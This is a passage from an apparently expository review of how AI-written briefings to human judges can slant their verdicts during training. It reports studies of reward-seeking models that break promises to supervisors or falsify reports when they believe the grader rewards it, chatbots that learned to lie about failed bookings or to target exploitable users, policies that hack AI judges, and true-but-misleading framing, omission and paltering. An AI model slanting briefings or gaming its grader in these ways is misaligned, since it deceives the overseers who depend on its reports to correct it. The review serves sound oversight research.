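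In a setting modelled on therapy, where only 2% of users rewarded harmful answers, the chatbot learned to identify those users from notes about their personality and treated everyone else properly. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will rate it, so it can't target individuals this way. That protection would weaken if judges could question the briefer, because their questions would reveal what they cared about.

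The other result concerns filters. In a booking task, the chatbot's booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. Training on approval taught the chatbot to claim it had made the booking. The researchers then used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. It told one person who had worried about subtitles that a film festival could be tiring and suggested watching a shorter film first. A filter that removed only false statements from the clinic's briefings could have a similar effect, since the most favourable briefing in the table would pass it.

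These users were simulated, and the researchers chose settings in which harmful answers would earn approval. The experiments therefore show what training can do with exploitable feedback, but not how often real judges provide it.

### When a model learns what its grader wants

The slant described so far does not require a model to understand the judge. A model that forms beliefs about what its grader rewards could slant a briefing on a subject that never came up in training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a way to test whether a model acts on such beliefs in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that changing its beliefs about the grader changes its behaviour.

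The method trains two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. The documents describe only the preferences and never show an AI system acting on them, so the model can't just copy an example. If the copies then differ in the direction their graders reward, the model is following the grader over the company that built it.

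In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark and colleagues tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if documents said that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time if they said it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap also widened over training in a test where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. Falsifying reports in this way is quite close to slanting a briefing.

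The increase seems specific to graders. On tests of coding style, versions from later in training followed the grader more, but their preferences among users, the company's leadership and an invented EU law changed comparatively little. A separate model that other researchers had trained to cheat on its tests shifted towards the grader's preferred coding style by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

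These were mostly coding tasks with automated graders, and safety training might have changed the results. But the 9% figure matters as much as the 87%, because a reward-seeking briefer would probably report the ten lost patients if it believed that judges were scoring candour. It could therefore score well on an announced honesty test, and that score would tell developers little about its other briefings.

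### How strongly different arrangements reward slant

The incentive to slant a briefing is strongest when the policy briefs judges on its own action and training uses their verdict to reinforce everything the policy wrote, including the briefing. The calculation with three briefings applies directly to this case.

Developers might instead ask a sibling of the policy, a second instance with the same weights, to write the briefing as a neutral reporter. If the verdict reinforces the sibling's briefing as well as the policy's action, the incentive to slant the briefing is unchanged. If it reinforces only the action, training no longer directly selects favourable briefings, but habits the policy learns can still spread to the sibling through the shared weights. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour learned in one setting often carried over to others. The pressure on the sibling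 is therefore weaker in this second case, but its direction is harder to predict.

A separate briefer trained on judges' satisfaction with the briefing gains nothing directly when they approve the action, but it may still learn to tell them what they already think. Shapira and colleagues show that if raters favour answers that agree with them, the learned reward can carry the same bias, and optimisation then amplifies it. A judge who distrusts the clinic's system might get an alarming briefing, and an enthusiast a glowing one. Both could become worse informed while average approval stayed about the same, so checking only the average would miss the slant.

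Freezing the briefer removes all direct training pressure on its text, but the policy can still exploit its errors, as it could with a frozen simulator. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, provides some evidence on how far such exploitation can go, although that study froze the judge, not a briefer. Wang trained two small models to solve school maths problems, using AI judges that saw each solution but not the correct answer. Averaged over repeated runs, accuracy on new problems rose by no more than four percentage points in any of the twelve pairings of model and judge, but the judges accepted more of the answers in all eleven pairings where Wang recorded the acceptance rate.

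In one pairing, acceptance rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. The accepted wrong answers were often fluent solutions with a small slip, such as adding 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. Training on the correct answers instead of the accepted ones raised the larger model's accuracy by about five points. It gave no clear gain for the smaller model, which may have been too weak to improve.

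Better judges helped only partly. Late in training, the strongest judge from one family still accepted about half of all wrong answers, while the other judges accepted between 76% and 99%. Results also varied widely between judges of similar size from different families. Wang's models were very small by current standards, so the exact rates probably don't apply to a modern briefer. The mechanism still could, because the judges' errors existed before training began and the policy only had to find them.

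Freezing the briefer also doesn't prevent selection among its finished drafts. Shapira and colleagues analyse a common technique in which a model writes several answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. Suppose the frozen briefer writes each of the three clinic briefings equally often, and developers have it write four drafts and show judges the one with the highest predicted approval. Judges then see the most favourable briefing whenever it is among the four drafts, which happens 80% of the time, almost the same share as after training.

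## How true statements can mislead a judge

The clinic briefing that training came to favour contained only true statements, but it left out the ten patients who stopped coming. Omission is the simplest way to slant a true account, but a briefer can also slant one that includes every relevant fact.

### Slanting a fixed set of facts

Suppose the clinic's briefer has six facts. Three favour double-booking: the average wait for an appointment fell from 20 days to 15, the change reached 1,000 patients a month, and the clinic hired no extra staff. Three count against it: fifty patients waited over two hours, most of them were poor and had no car, and ten of them stopped coming within a year.

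Selection is the choice of which facts to include. If the briefer reports the three benefits and the two-hour waits but nothing else, the judge will think the waits were the only harm and won't know that anyone lost their doctor. This is the hardest kind of slant to notice, because nothing in the text shows that a fact is missing.

The briefer could instead include all six facts but give them unequal space. They might write a paragraph about what five days mean to someone waiting for a test result and half a sentence about the ten lost patients. The order of the facts can also affect the judgment. A judge who first reads that waits fell by a quarter may see the long delays as a side effect of a success. If the lost patients come first, the same judge may see the shorter waits as an excuse.

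A briefer can also replace numbers with vague words. "Ten patients stopped coming within a year" might become "some patients stopped coming", which is still true but could mean two people or two hundred. This slants the briefing if the briefer keeps exact figures for the benefits and uses vague words for the harms. Finally, wording can change how serious a fact seems. "Only ten patients moved on" and "ten patients lost contact with their doctor" could describe the same ten people.

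### Choosing which consequences to count

Someone who describes consequences also has to decide what to measure. Suppose that none of the ten patients left in the first month, and that reminder calls would have shortened waits just as much as double-booking did. All of these statements would then be true:

| Choice | A favourable version | An unfavourable version |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | No patients left in the first month | Ten patients left within a year |
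| Whose effects count | Current patients get appointments five days sooner | Ten former patients no longer see a doctor here |
| Baseline | Waits are five days shorter than before | Reminder calls would have achieved the same without the delays |
| Average or worst-off | Patients waited 16 minutes on average on the day | Fifty patients waited over two hours |
| Percentage or count | 1% of patients stopped coming | Ten people stopped coming |

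A judge can easily mistake a cut-off date for a routine reporting convention, since many organisations report monthly or quarterly. A long horizon can mislead as much as a short one, because a terrible week would barely show in a ten-year average.

A briefing that covers only current patients leaves out the people the clinic harmed most. Suppose the forty delayed patients who stayed rate the clinic 3 out of 5, and the ten who left would have rated it 1. The average for all fifty is 2.6, but a survey of the forty who stayed gives 3.0. Satisfaction seems to have improved because the least satisfied patients left.

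The choice of baseline can make a benefit look larger or smaller. If the 20-day wait came from an unusually bad winter and the normal wait was 16 days, double-booking saved one day compared with a normal month, not five.

The 16-minute average is correct if fifty patients waited 130 minutes each and the other 950 waited ten. Percentages can also mislead, because they depend on which group the briefer divides by. The ten lost patients are 1% of the clinic's patients that month but 20% of those it delayed. Totals can make the harm look trivial. The shorter waits add up to 5,000 days a month and the long delays to about 108 hours, but patients spend those days at home or at work and the hours in a waiting room.

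A briefer has to choose how to present each figure. But if it uses counts for benefits and percentages for harms, and switches whenever that would make the action look better, it is probably choosing the format to produce the desired verdict.

### Framing effects and paltering

Two logically equivalent descriptions can lead people to different decisions, which psychologists call a framing effect. In the best-known demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked people to imagine a disease outbreak that would kill 600 people unless the government acted. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain programme.

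Another group got the same options with different wording. Under the certain programme, 400 people would die. Under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain programme. The usual explanation is that people prefer certainty when they think about gains but will take risks to avoid losses. The word "saved" suggests a starting point where everyone is dead, while "die" suggests one where everyone is alive.

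A briefer could use this in the clinic. Suppose double-booking is certain to lose the clinic ten of the fifty delayed patients, while another schedule has a two-thirds chance of losing nobody and a one-third chance of losing thirty. Both lose ten on average. If people respond as they did to the disease problem, a briefer who wants double-booking approved should write that forty of the fifty will stay, because writing that ten will leave would make the other schedule more attractive.

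The two wordings are equivalent only if people read the numbers as exact. Someone who takes "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200" has a good reason to prefer that programme, so the reversal might partly reflect a sensible guess about what the speaker meant. Framing would be no safer in a briefing, because a judge could read "forty patients will stay" the same way. Rewording also changes people's answers to moral dilemmas.

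Framing can happen by accident, but paltering is the deliberate use of true statements to create a false impression. It differs from lying because each statement is true, and from staying silent because the speaker actively encourages the false belief. Suppose a judge asks whether delays drove anyone away from a clinic, and the AI system answers that the clinic saw 1,000 patients this month. The answer is true, but the judge will probably take it to mean that no one left because of delays.

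In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) measured how well paltering, or misleading people with true statements, works. They had 80 students play sellers of land that would be worth much more to a commercial developer than to a home builder. Each student negotiated in person with a buyer who secretly worked for the researchers and planned a commercial development. The researchers prompted the students to ask about the buyer's plans. Some buyers told the truth, some lied, and some paltered, starting their answer with the true statement that they had only ever developed residential property.

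| Buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Lowest price sellers would accept |
|---|---:|---:|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million |
| Paltering | 8% | $46.5 million |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million |

Paltering, which means using true statements to mislead, deceived people almost as well as lying, and the differences between the two were not statistically significant. Sellers trusted buyers who paltered about as much as honest ones until they learned the truth, when their trust in the palterers fell sharply. Judges briefed by an AI system might never learn the truth, because they might never be told what the briefing left out.

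People also find paltering easier to justify than lying. In an online experiment with 550 people, Rogers and colleagues asked each person to choose between an honest and a misleading message about a used car. The misleading message was chosen by 55% of people when it was a lie and 71% when it was a palter, even though the palter gave them a smaller chance of a sale. In a survey of 184 executives, 52% said they paltered in at least some of their negotiations, and 21% said the same about lying.

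The survey needs a caveat because one of the researchers, Francesca Gino, was later accused of fabricating data in other papers, which she denies. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a web page on where the paper's data came from, three of the four other researchers say that Gino helped collect the data for the survey but not for the experiments, and the fourth doesn't know.

Paltering requires an intention to mislead, but training can produce true yet misleading answers without that intention. A rule that bans only false statements might make slanted answers seem more acceptable to the people who write them, if they share the executives' view that true statements are more honest.

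### The JANUS benchmark

Language models already slant true accounts when they have a reason to. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) introduces a benchmark that measures this while keeping the facts fixed. It has 160 scenarios, 20 in each of eight areas, including healthcare, finance and law. In each scenario, somebody faces a decision and the model has six facts, three in favour and three against. A language model drafted the facts, and the researchers reviewed and corrected them.

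The model writes two summaries of the same facts in the same shuffled order. For the neutral summary, its instructions are to help the reader decide and to use only the facts provided. For the other, the instructions give it a role and a goal. In one scenario, it is an enrolment specialist whose employer wants more families to join a health insurance plan. It is never told to mislead anyone.

Giannouris and colleagues then score both summaries on five measures. For selection, emphasis, loss of numbers and wording, the result is the difference

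$$D=\psi(y^{G})-\psi(y^{N})$$

where *ψ* is the score, *y^G* is the summary written with a goal and *y^N* is the neutral one. Order works in almost the same way, except that it counts only facts that appear in both summaries. A positive result means that the goal shifted the summary in its own favour or, for numbers, that more of them disappeared. The table applies each measure to the clinic's six facts and then gives the results for 12 model configurations.

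| Measure | How to score one summary | A clinic example | Lowest to highest shift | Mean shift |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Selection | Share of favourable facts included, minus share of unfavourable ones | Omit only the ten lost patients: 1 − 2/3 = 0.33 | −0.004 to 0.031 | 0.006 |
| Emphasis | Text on favourable facts minus text on unfavourable ones, divided by the total of both | 60 words against 20: 40/80 = 0.5 | −0.028 to 0.146 | 0.056 |
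| Order | Share of favourable–unfavourable pairs in which the favourable fact comes first; ties count half | All three benefits first: 9/9 = 1 | 0.035 to 0.171 | 0.106 |
| Loss of numbers | Share of the original numbers that are missing | Three of six numbers missing: 0.5 | −0.005 to 0.039 | 0.016 |
| Wording | Average over all mentions of a fact: 1 if the wording favours the goal, 0 if neutral, −1 if it works against the goal | "Only ten patients", with five neutral mentions: 1/6 = 0.17 | 0.146 to 0.305 | 0.202 |

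The 12 configurations came from the GPT, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen families, and some models were tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Summaries written with a goal still included 98.9% of favourable facts and 98.5% of unfavourable ones, but the goal changed the wording significantly in all 12 configurations and the order in 11. The average shift in wording was equivalent to making one neutral mention in five favourable. The average shift in order was equivalent to moving a favourable fact ahead of an unfavourable one in about one of the nine pairs. The five scales aren't directly comparable, so the ranking is approximate.

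In the insurance scenario, for example, one fact was that a family might have to pay up to $8,900 a year. The neutral summary included this figure and a warning that costs could be unpredictable. The enrolment specialist's summary called the maximum "just $8,900" and presented the lack of ordinary cover outside the insurer's network as an "emergency safety net". Both summaries mentioned all six facts, so a check for missing facts would have found no difference. The specialist's summary also claimed that the network restriction kept premiums low, which none of the facts supported.

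Neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning reliably reduced the slant. DeepSeek v4 had the largest average shift when it reasoned first, while reasoning lowered the average for the largest Qwen model. Subject area mattered more than model size or reasoning. Slant was strongest in media, workplace and finance scenarios and close to zero for most models in law, perhaps because legal writing has stronger conventions of caution.

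A small model, Qwen3-8B, did the scoring. It agreed with a human check on 97.8% of decisions about whether a fact was present but on only 79% of decisions about wording. When a larger model rescored the wording for two of the tested models, the shifts grew from 0.19 and 0.23 to 0.29 and 0.32. So the direction of the result seems reliable, but the exact size depends on the scorer.

Two people also compared 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which summary in each pair had a goal. In the highest-scoring pairs, they said in 56% of judgements that the summary with a goal gave a more favourable impression than the facts justified, compared with 14% in the lowest-scoring pairs. Unlike a judge reading a briefing, they had all six facts, so the comparison shows that people can recognise this slant when they have the facts, but not how often it would change a judge's verdict.

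In JANUS, the models also got their goal from instructions, whereas in training they would learn it from rewards. This may explain why a simple remedy worked fairly well. Giannouris and colleagues added an instruction to cover every fact and not to soften or amplify any of them. In the two models they tested, this cut the shift in wording from 0.18 to 0.07 and from 0.23 to 0.09. An instruction might work less well against a habit that training had rewarded thousands of times.

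The low rate of omission might not carry over either. A model asked to summarize six facts can easily include them all, but a policy that describes a year at the clinic has to choose from hundreds of effects, and nobody gives the judge a list of the ones it left out. When Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on user approval, one of the main things the chatbots learned was to leave out bad consequences.

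### What a rational judge could recover

A perfectly rational judge who had all the facts would ignore their order and any flattering adjectives, and so would be immune to most of what JANUS measures. Even a judge who knows exactly how the briefer chooses what information to produce would find those choices harder to correct for.

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, show this with a prosecutor who decides what to investigate and must then report the full result. To apply their numbers to the clinic, suppose that 30% of the schedules its system proposes are acceptable, and that a judge approves any schedule with at least a 50% chance of being acceptable. The briefer decides to check whether any patients leave within three months. Every acceptable schedule passes this check, but so do three in seven of the unacceptable ones, because their harm appears later.

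Out of 100 schedules, the 30 acceptable ones pass along with 30 of the 70 unacceptable ones. When the judge learns that a schedule has passed, the probability that it is acceptable is

$$\frac{0.3\times 1}{0.3\times 1+0.7\times\frac{3}{7}}=\frac{0.3}{0.6}=0.5$$

This is just enough, so the judge approves all 60. The briefer has not lied or hidden any results, and the judge knew how weak the check was.

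| What the judge learns | Schedules approved | Correct verdicts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 0% | 70% |
| Whether the schedule passed the chosen check | 60% | 70% |
| Whether the schedule is acceptable | 30% | 100% |

Full disclosure would halve the approval rate. The last column shows that the briefing doesn't make the judge right more often. Without a briefing, the judge would reject everything and be right about the 70 unacceptable schedules. With it, the judge correctly approves 30 and correctly rejects 40, which is also 70 correct decisions. The briefing contains real information, but the briefer has designed it so that all the benefit goes to the briefer.

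This kind of persuasion is limited because a rational judge's beliefs must be right on average. If *p* is the share of acceptable actions and *t* is the probability of acceptability the judge requires before approving one, the approval rate can't exceed *p*/*t* when *p* is below *t*. Here the limit is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. A stricter judge who required 90% would approve at most a third of the schedules, and nine in ten of those would be acceptable.

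Lang and colleagues found that the gap between apparent and true value disappears if a judge knows exactly how the policy behaves. The judge here does know, and the judge's beliefs are correct on average. The judge assigns a 50% chance to each of the 60 schedules that pass and zero to the 40 that fail, which averages 30%. Approval still doubles, because a yes-or-no verdict turns a 50% belief into full approval. If the judge reported the probability instead, and training used that number as the reward, the average reward would be 0.3 whichever check the briefer chose. This protection works only if the judge updates perfectly and knows how the briefer chooses the check.

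Real judges are easier to mislead. A judge who mistook the three-month check for a thorough one would approve every schedule that passed it, and the briefer could then pick an even easier check. Kamenica and Gentzkow also assume that the briefer can't distort or conceal a result after seeing it. A policy that runs several checks and reports only the best result violates this assumption.

On the other hand, their prosecutor knows how likely the judge thinks guilt is, while a policy in training usually receives only verdicts. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (Rosenthal, 2025) studies a prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. If the court requires a 50% probability of guilt, at least 20% of defendants must be guilty, but the true share could be much higher. That uncertainty makes it harder to work out the best check in advance. A policy trained over many rounds doesn't have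 to, because it can try different briefings and keep whatever wins approval.

### When silence counts against the briefer

A judge is harder to mislead by omission if the judge knows that the briefer already has the facts. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyses a salesman who can report or conceal information about a product but can't misreport it. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect when the salesman withholds something, the buyer should assume that the missing information is very bad. The salesman's best response is therefore to disclose everything. Sanford Grossman published a similar result the same year.

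The argument works by unravelling. Suppose a judge knows that between 0 and 20 patients left the clinic, with every number equally likely, and that the policy has the exact figure. If the policy doesn't report it, the judge might guess 10. A policy with a figure below 10 would then do better by reporting it. Silence would therefore mean that at least 10 patients left, and the judge's guess would rise to 15. Now a policy with a figure of 12 would also do better by reporting it. This continues until only a policy that lost all 20 patients has no reason to report the number.

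This solution depends on the judge knowing that the policy has the figure. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose product test is sometimes inconclusive, so a seller with a bad result can stay silent and look like one with no result. In the clinic example, suppose the policy has no data on departures half the time, and the true number is equally likely to be zero or twenty. The policy reports a zero and otherwise stays silent. Two-thirds of silences then come from a policy without data, so a rational judge who gets no report expects about 13 departures, even when the policy is hiding twenty.

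Judges of AI systems will often be unable to tell easily whether a policy estimated next year's departures and left them out or never considered them, and they may not think to ask. Scepticism also requires facts that somebody can check, and nobody can check a forecast about next year yet. A judge could require a figure for departures in every briefing, which would at least make an omission visible.

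People are also less sceptical than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which senders had private information that they could reveal to receivers. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers who hadn't had repeated feedback assumed the withheld information was better than it was. Senders predicted receivers' actions fairly accurately, and those who expected trusting receivers withheld more.

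A judge of long-term consequences doesn't get repeated feedback. If the ten patients leave a year after the verdict, the judge never learns that the silence about departures was a bad sign. But the policy can learn from every verdict how much it can leave out before judges object.

### Testing language models as strategic persuaders

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) uses the economic theory to build a test of persuasion. One language model tries to move another towards supporting a claim taken from existing collections of debates and arguments. The receiving model gives its position on a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". The best persuader, DeepSeek-R1, moved a small Llama model by an average of 0.23 points with one message and 1.27 points over three rounds. Being able to respond to the receiver therefore made persuasion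 much more effective, which is a reason for caution about letting judges question a briefer that gains from their approval.

The results fitted the theory in some respects. Persuasion generally worked better when the receiver started with medium or high confidence in the claim than with low confidence. The larger persuaders also varied their messages more from round to round. In the researchers' classification, the persuaders' most common strategies were giving evidence, appealing to credibility and describing the impact of a decision, which is essentially what a consequence briefing does.

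Cheng and You then used reinforcement learning to reward a very small model (three billion parameters) for moving the receiver. Over three rounds, its average effect rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points. The training also helped against receivers it hadn't practised on. Against a Mistral model, for example, the effect rose from 1.34 to as much as 1.67. This suggests the model had learned something more general than the weaknesses of one receiver, although the gain against a Qwen model was small.

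The score measures how far the receiver's opinion moved, whether or not the arguments were true, so unlike JANUS it doesn't isolate slant created by true statements. The persuaders also date from early 2025 or before and are well behind current models. The bigger limitation is that the study tested persuasion only on models. Forty-five people read transcripts and judged the receiving model's changes of opinion to be mostly reasonable in direction and size. But the receivers differed widely. After a single message from DeepSeek-R1, the Llama model moved by 0.23 points and the Mistral model by 1.48, so neither figure is a reliable guide to how far a human judge would move.

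## How far AI-written explanations move opinions and moral judgements

A language model that changes its position under pressure is a poor substitute for a human subject, but researchers have also tested AI persuasion on tens of thousands of people. Most of these experiments concern political opinions, and a few concern moral judgements. None of them asked people to read a briefing and give a verdict that a developer then used for training, so the results apply only indirectly to the clinic's judges.

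### Conversations about politics

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with several kinds of human persuader. In their first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table gives the average shift towards the persuader's side, compared with the control group.

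| Persuader | Shift in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---:|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but AI still beat them by 4.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. In the next experiment, these debaters made about 50% more factual claims than before but still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

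The four preregistered experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the fourth, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for fundraisers from a firm that used to collect for the charity.

### The volume of information

The two sides differed most obviously in how much they wrote. A typical message from a debater had 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested an AI that averaged 55 words a message and took about 92 seconds to reply. Its lead over the coached debaters was zero, give or take 1.7 points.

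The slower AI also made fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across all the human and AI groups in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Nobody knows yet why the number of claims matters so much. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that persuades a particular person, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

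This test changed length and speed together, so it can't separate their effects. Speed would hardly matter to a judge reading a finished briefing, but length probably would. The terse AI was as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world and kept about 70% of the faster version's effect. It averaged 55 words a message and about six messages a conversation, or some 350 words, which would fit on one page. Short briefings should therefore reduce this kind of influence but not remove it.

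In earlier experiments with 76,977 British adults, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) linked persuasion to the volume of information. They instructed 19 language models to persuade people and randomly varied the instructions. Telling a model to use facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Recasting the issue in terms of people's moral values worked less well than the plain instruction. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than half a point on average, so a briefer wouldn't need to know much about a judge to influence them.

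The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Accuracy may fall because a model that has to produce 25 facts in one conversation runs out of good ones. The false claims don't seem to explain the added persuasion, since when the researchers told another model to make up information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. If false claims add little persuasion, removing them from a briefing would correct the judge's understanding of the facts but might leave most of the briefing's persuasive effect in place.

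People can't be relied on to notice the errors. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

### Persuasion that nobody announces

In those experiments, people discussed a single proposal with a partner who clearly favoured one side. The bias in a slanted briefing would be less obvious. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested hidden persuasion on 3,160 American voters who used a chatbot the researchers had built. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation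 about the policy.

The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.) If the policy had been on a ballot, the hidden persuasion would have changed the vote by about 1 percentage point, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation would have changed it by about 21 points.

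Much of the difference probably came from people not being exposed to the argument. Four in ten people in the hidden-persuasion group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added features to encourage the topic. When the chatbot did raise it, the relevant sentences totalled about 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. But lack of exposure can't explain all of the difference, because the estimate only doubled, to 0.068, when Velez and colleagues adjusted for the people who never saw the argument. Brief asides also seem to persuade less than a discussion devoted to the subject.

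Low exposure wouldn't protect the clinic's judges, who would read a briefing on every case. A side experiment in the same project is closer to their situation. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some of them a favourable view and weighed the good against the bad for others. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations more than the balanced one, and a difference of 0.101 remained three weeks later. Everyone considered the topic and only the slant differed, as it would if one judge read a slanted briefing and another read a fair one.

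Explanations can also mislead when people expect help with a factual question. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 people rated whether news headlines or trivia statements were true, saw an AI's response, and could then change their rating. Some people saw only a label, such as "This is FALSE", and others also saw a sentence explaining it. Wrong labels misled people more when an explanation came with them, and deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking weren't reliably harder to mislead. Explanations whose reasons failed to support their conclusion were less convincing, which suggests that people paid some attention to the logic.

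An old model, GPT-3, wrote these explanations, and the researchers kept only the best of them. One of the paper's examples also raises doubt about the labels. It lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. If the experiment used the same label, at least one "deceptive" explanation may have persuaded people because it was right.

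### Advice on moral dilemmas

The clinic's judges have to decide whether conduct was acceptable, which is a different task from judging a headline or a tax policy. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested moral advice with a dilemma. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path, killing the stranger. Before judging whether pushing would be right, 1,269 Americans read advice for or against it. The researchers attributed the advice to either ChatGPT or an unnamed moral adviser, and gave it with or without reasons.

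| Apparent source | Reasons included | Said pushing was right, after advice for it | Said pushing was right, after advice against it |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| Moral adviser | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser | No | 78% | 19% |

The advice made a difference of more than 40 points in every row, and the reasons had no measurable additional effect. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people facing a painful choice welcome any way out of it. If that's right, a briefing might sway the clinic's judges merely by hinting at a verdict, for instance by saying that the scheduling system "worked as intended".

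These effects are very large, but they come from one extreme dilemma. Everyone in the experiment received advice, so we can't tell how people would have judged without it or which advice moved them more. The researchers also excluded anyone who couldn't correctly identify the adviser and the advice afterwards. People who remembered the advice may have been more influenced by it, which would make the effect look larger than it was.

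Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, found that reasons did matter. They gave 165 people 18 moral dilemmas. A control group answered alone, and the other groups first heard answers from an AI system, an AI system that added a sentence or two of justification, or four of the six other people on a video call. For 12 of the dilemmas, the researchers chose answers that went against what most people consider right. The "AI" was recordings of a synthetic voice, and the six people were working with the researchers.

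When the AI gave reasons, people followed it considerably more (by 0.80 standard deviations), and about as much as they followed the human group. Their motives seemed to differ, though. In the human group, 56% of the answers people gave aloud differed from the ones they wrote down privately, compared with under 3% in the group whose AI gave reasons. People may have gone along with the human group to avoid standing out.

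The comparison between the two AI groups rests on only about 80 people. The published analysis compares the AI and human groups with one another but not with the control group, so it can't show how far an AI's answer alone moved anyone. The conformity score is also unclear. It is described as the distance from answers derived from the control group, with a smaller distance meaning more conformity, but people who followed the odd answers should have moved further away.

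The two studies' findings about reasons may differ because their AI advisers gave different kinds of recommendations. Both choices in the trolley dilemma have respectable defenders, so a recommendation without a reason could be enough to sway someone either way. Venerina and colleagues had their AI give answers that most people would reject, and in interviews, some people who heard no justification said that the AI must be badly trained. A reason may therefore matter most when a recommendation would otherwise look like a mistake, as it would if a briefer sought approval for something that judges would normally condemn.

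### Changes that last

A briefing could also influence how a judge thinks about later cases. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed badly. Each person then discussed four acts with a chatbot that tried to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that avoided the moral question. The first chatbot argued for leniency if the original rating was above the middle of the scale and for strictness if it was below.

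| Discussion | People | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral conversation | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The ratings moved in the direction the chatbot argued for and stayed there. But the chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, and unusually high or low ratings tend to move that way anyway when people answer again, an effect called regression to the mean. The acts in the neutral conversations already had an average rating close to the middle, so the stability of their ratings doesn't rule this out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses did. Choosing the chatbot's direction at random would have been a more convincing test, especially with so few people.

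Their results don't fully support two of their other conclusions. They say that the effects grew stronger over the two weeks, but the difference between the immediate and later ratings wasn't statistically significant. Participants rated the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, which they take to show that people didn't notice the persuasion, but people can find a chatbot likeable while knowing that it disagrees with them.

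### What wording does by itself

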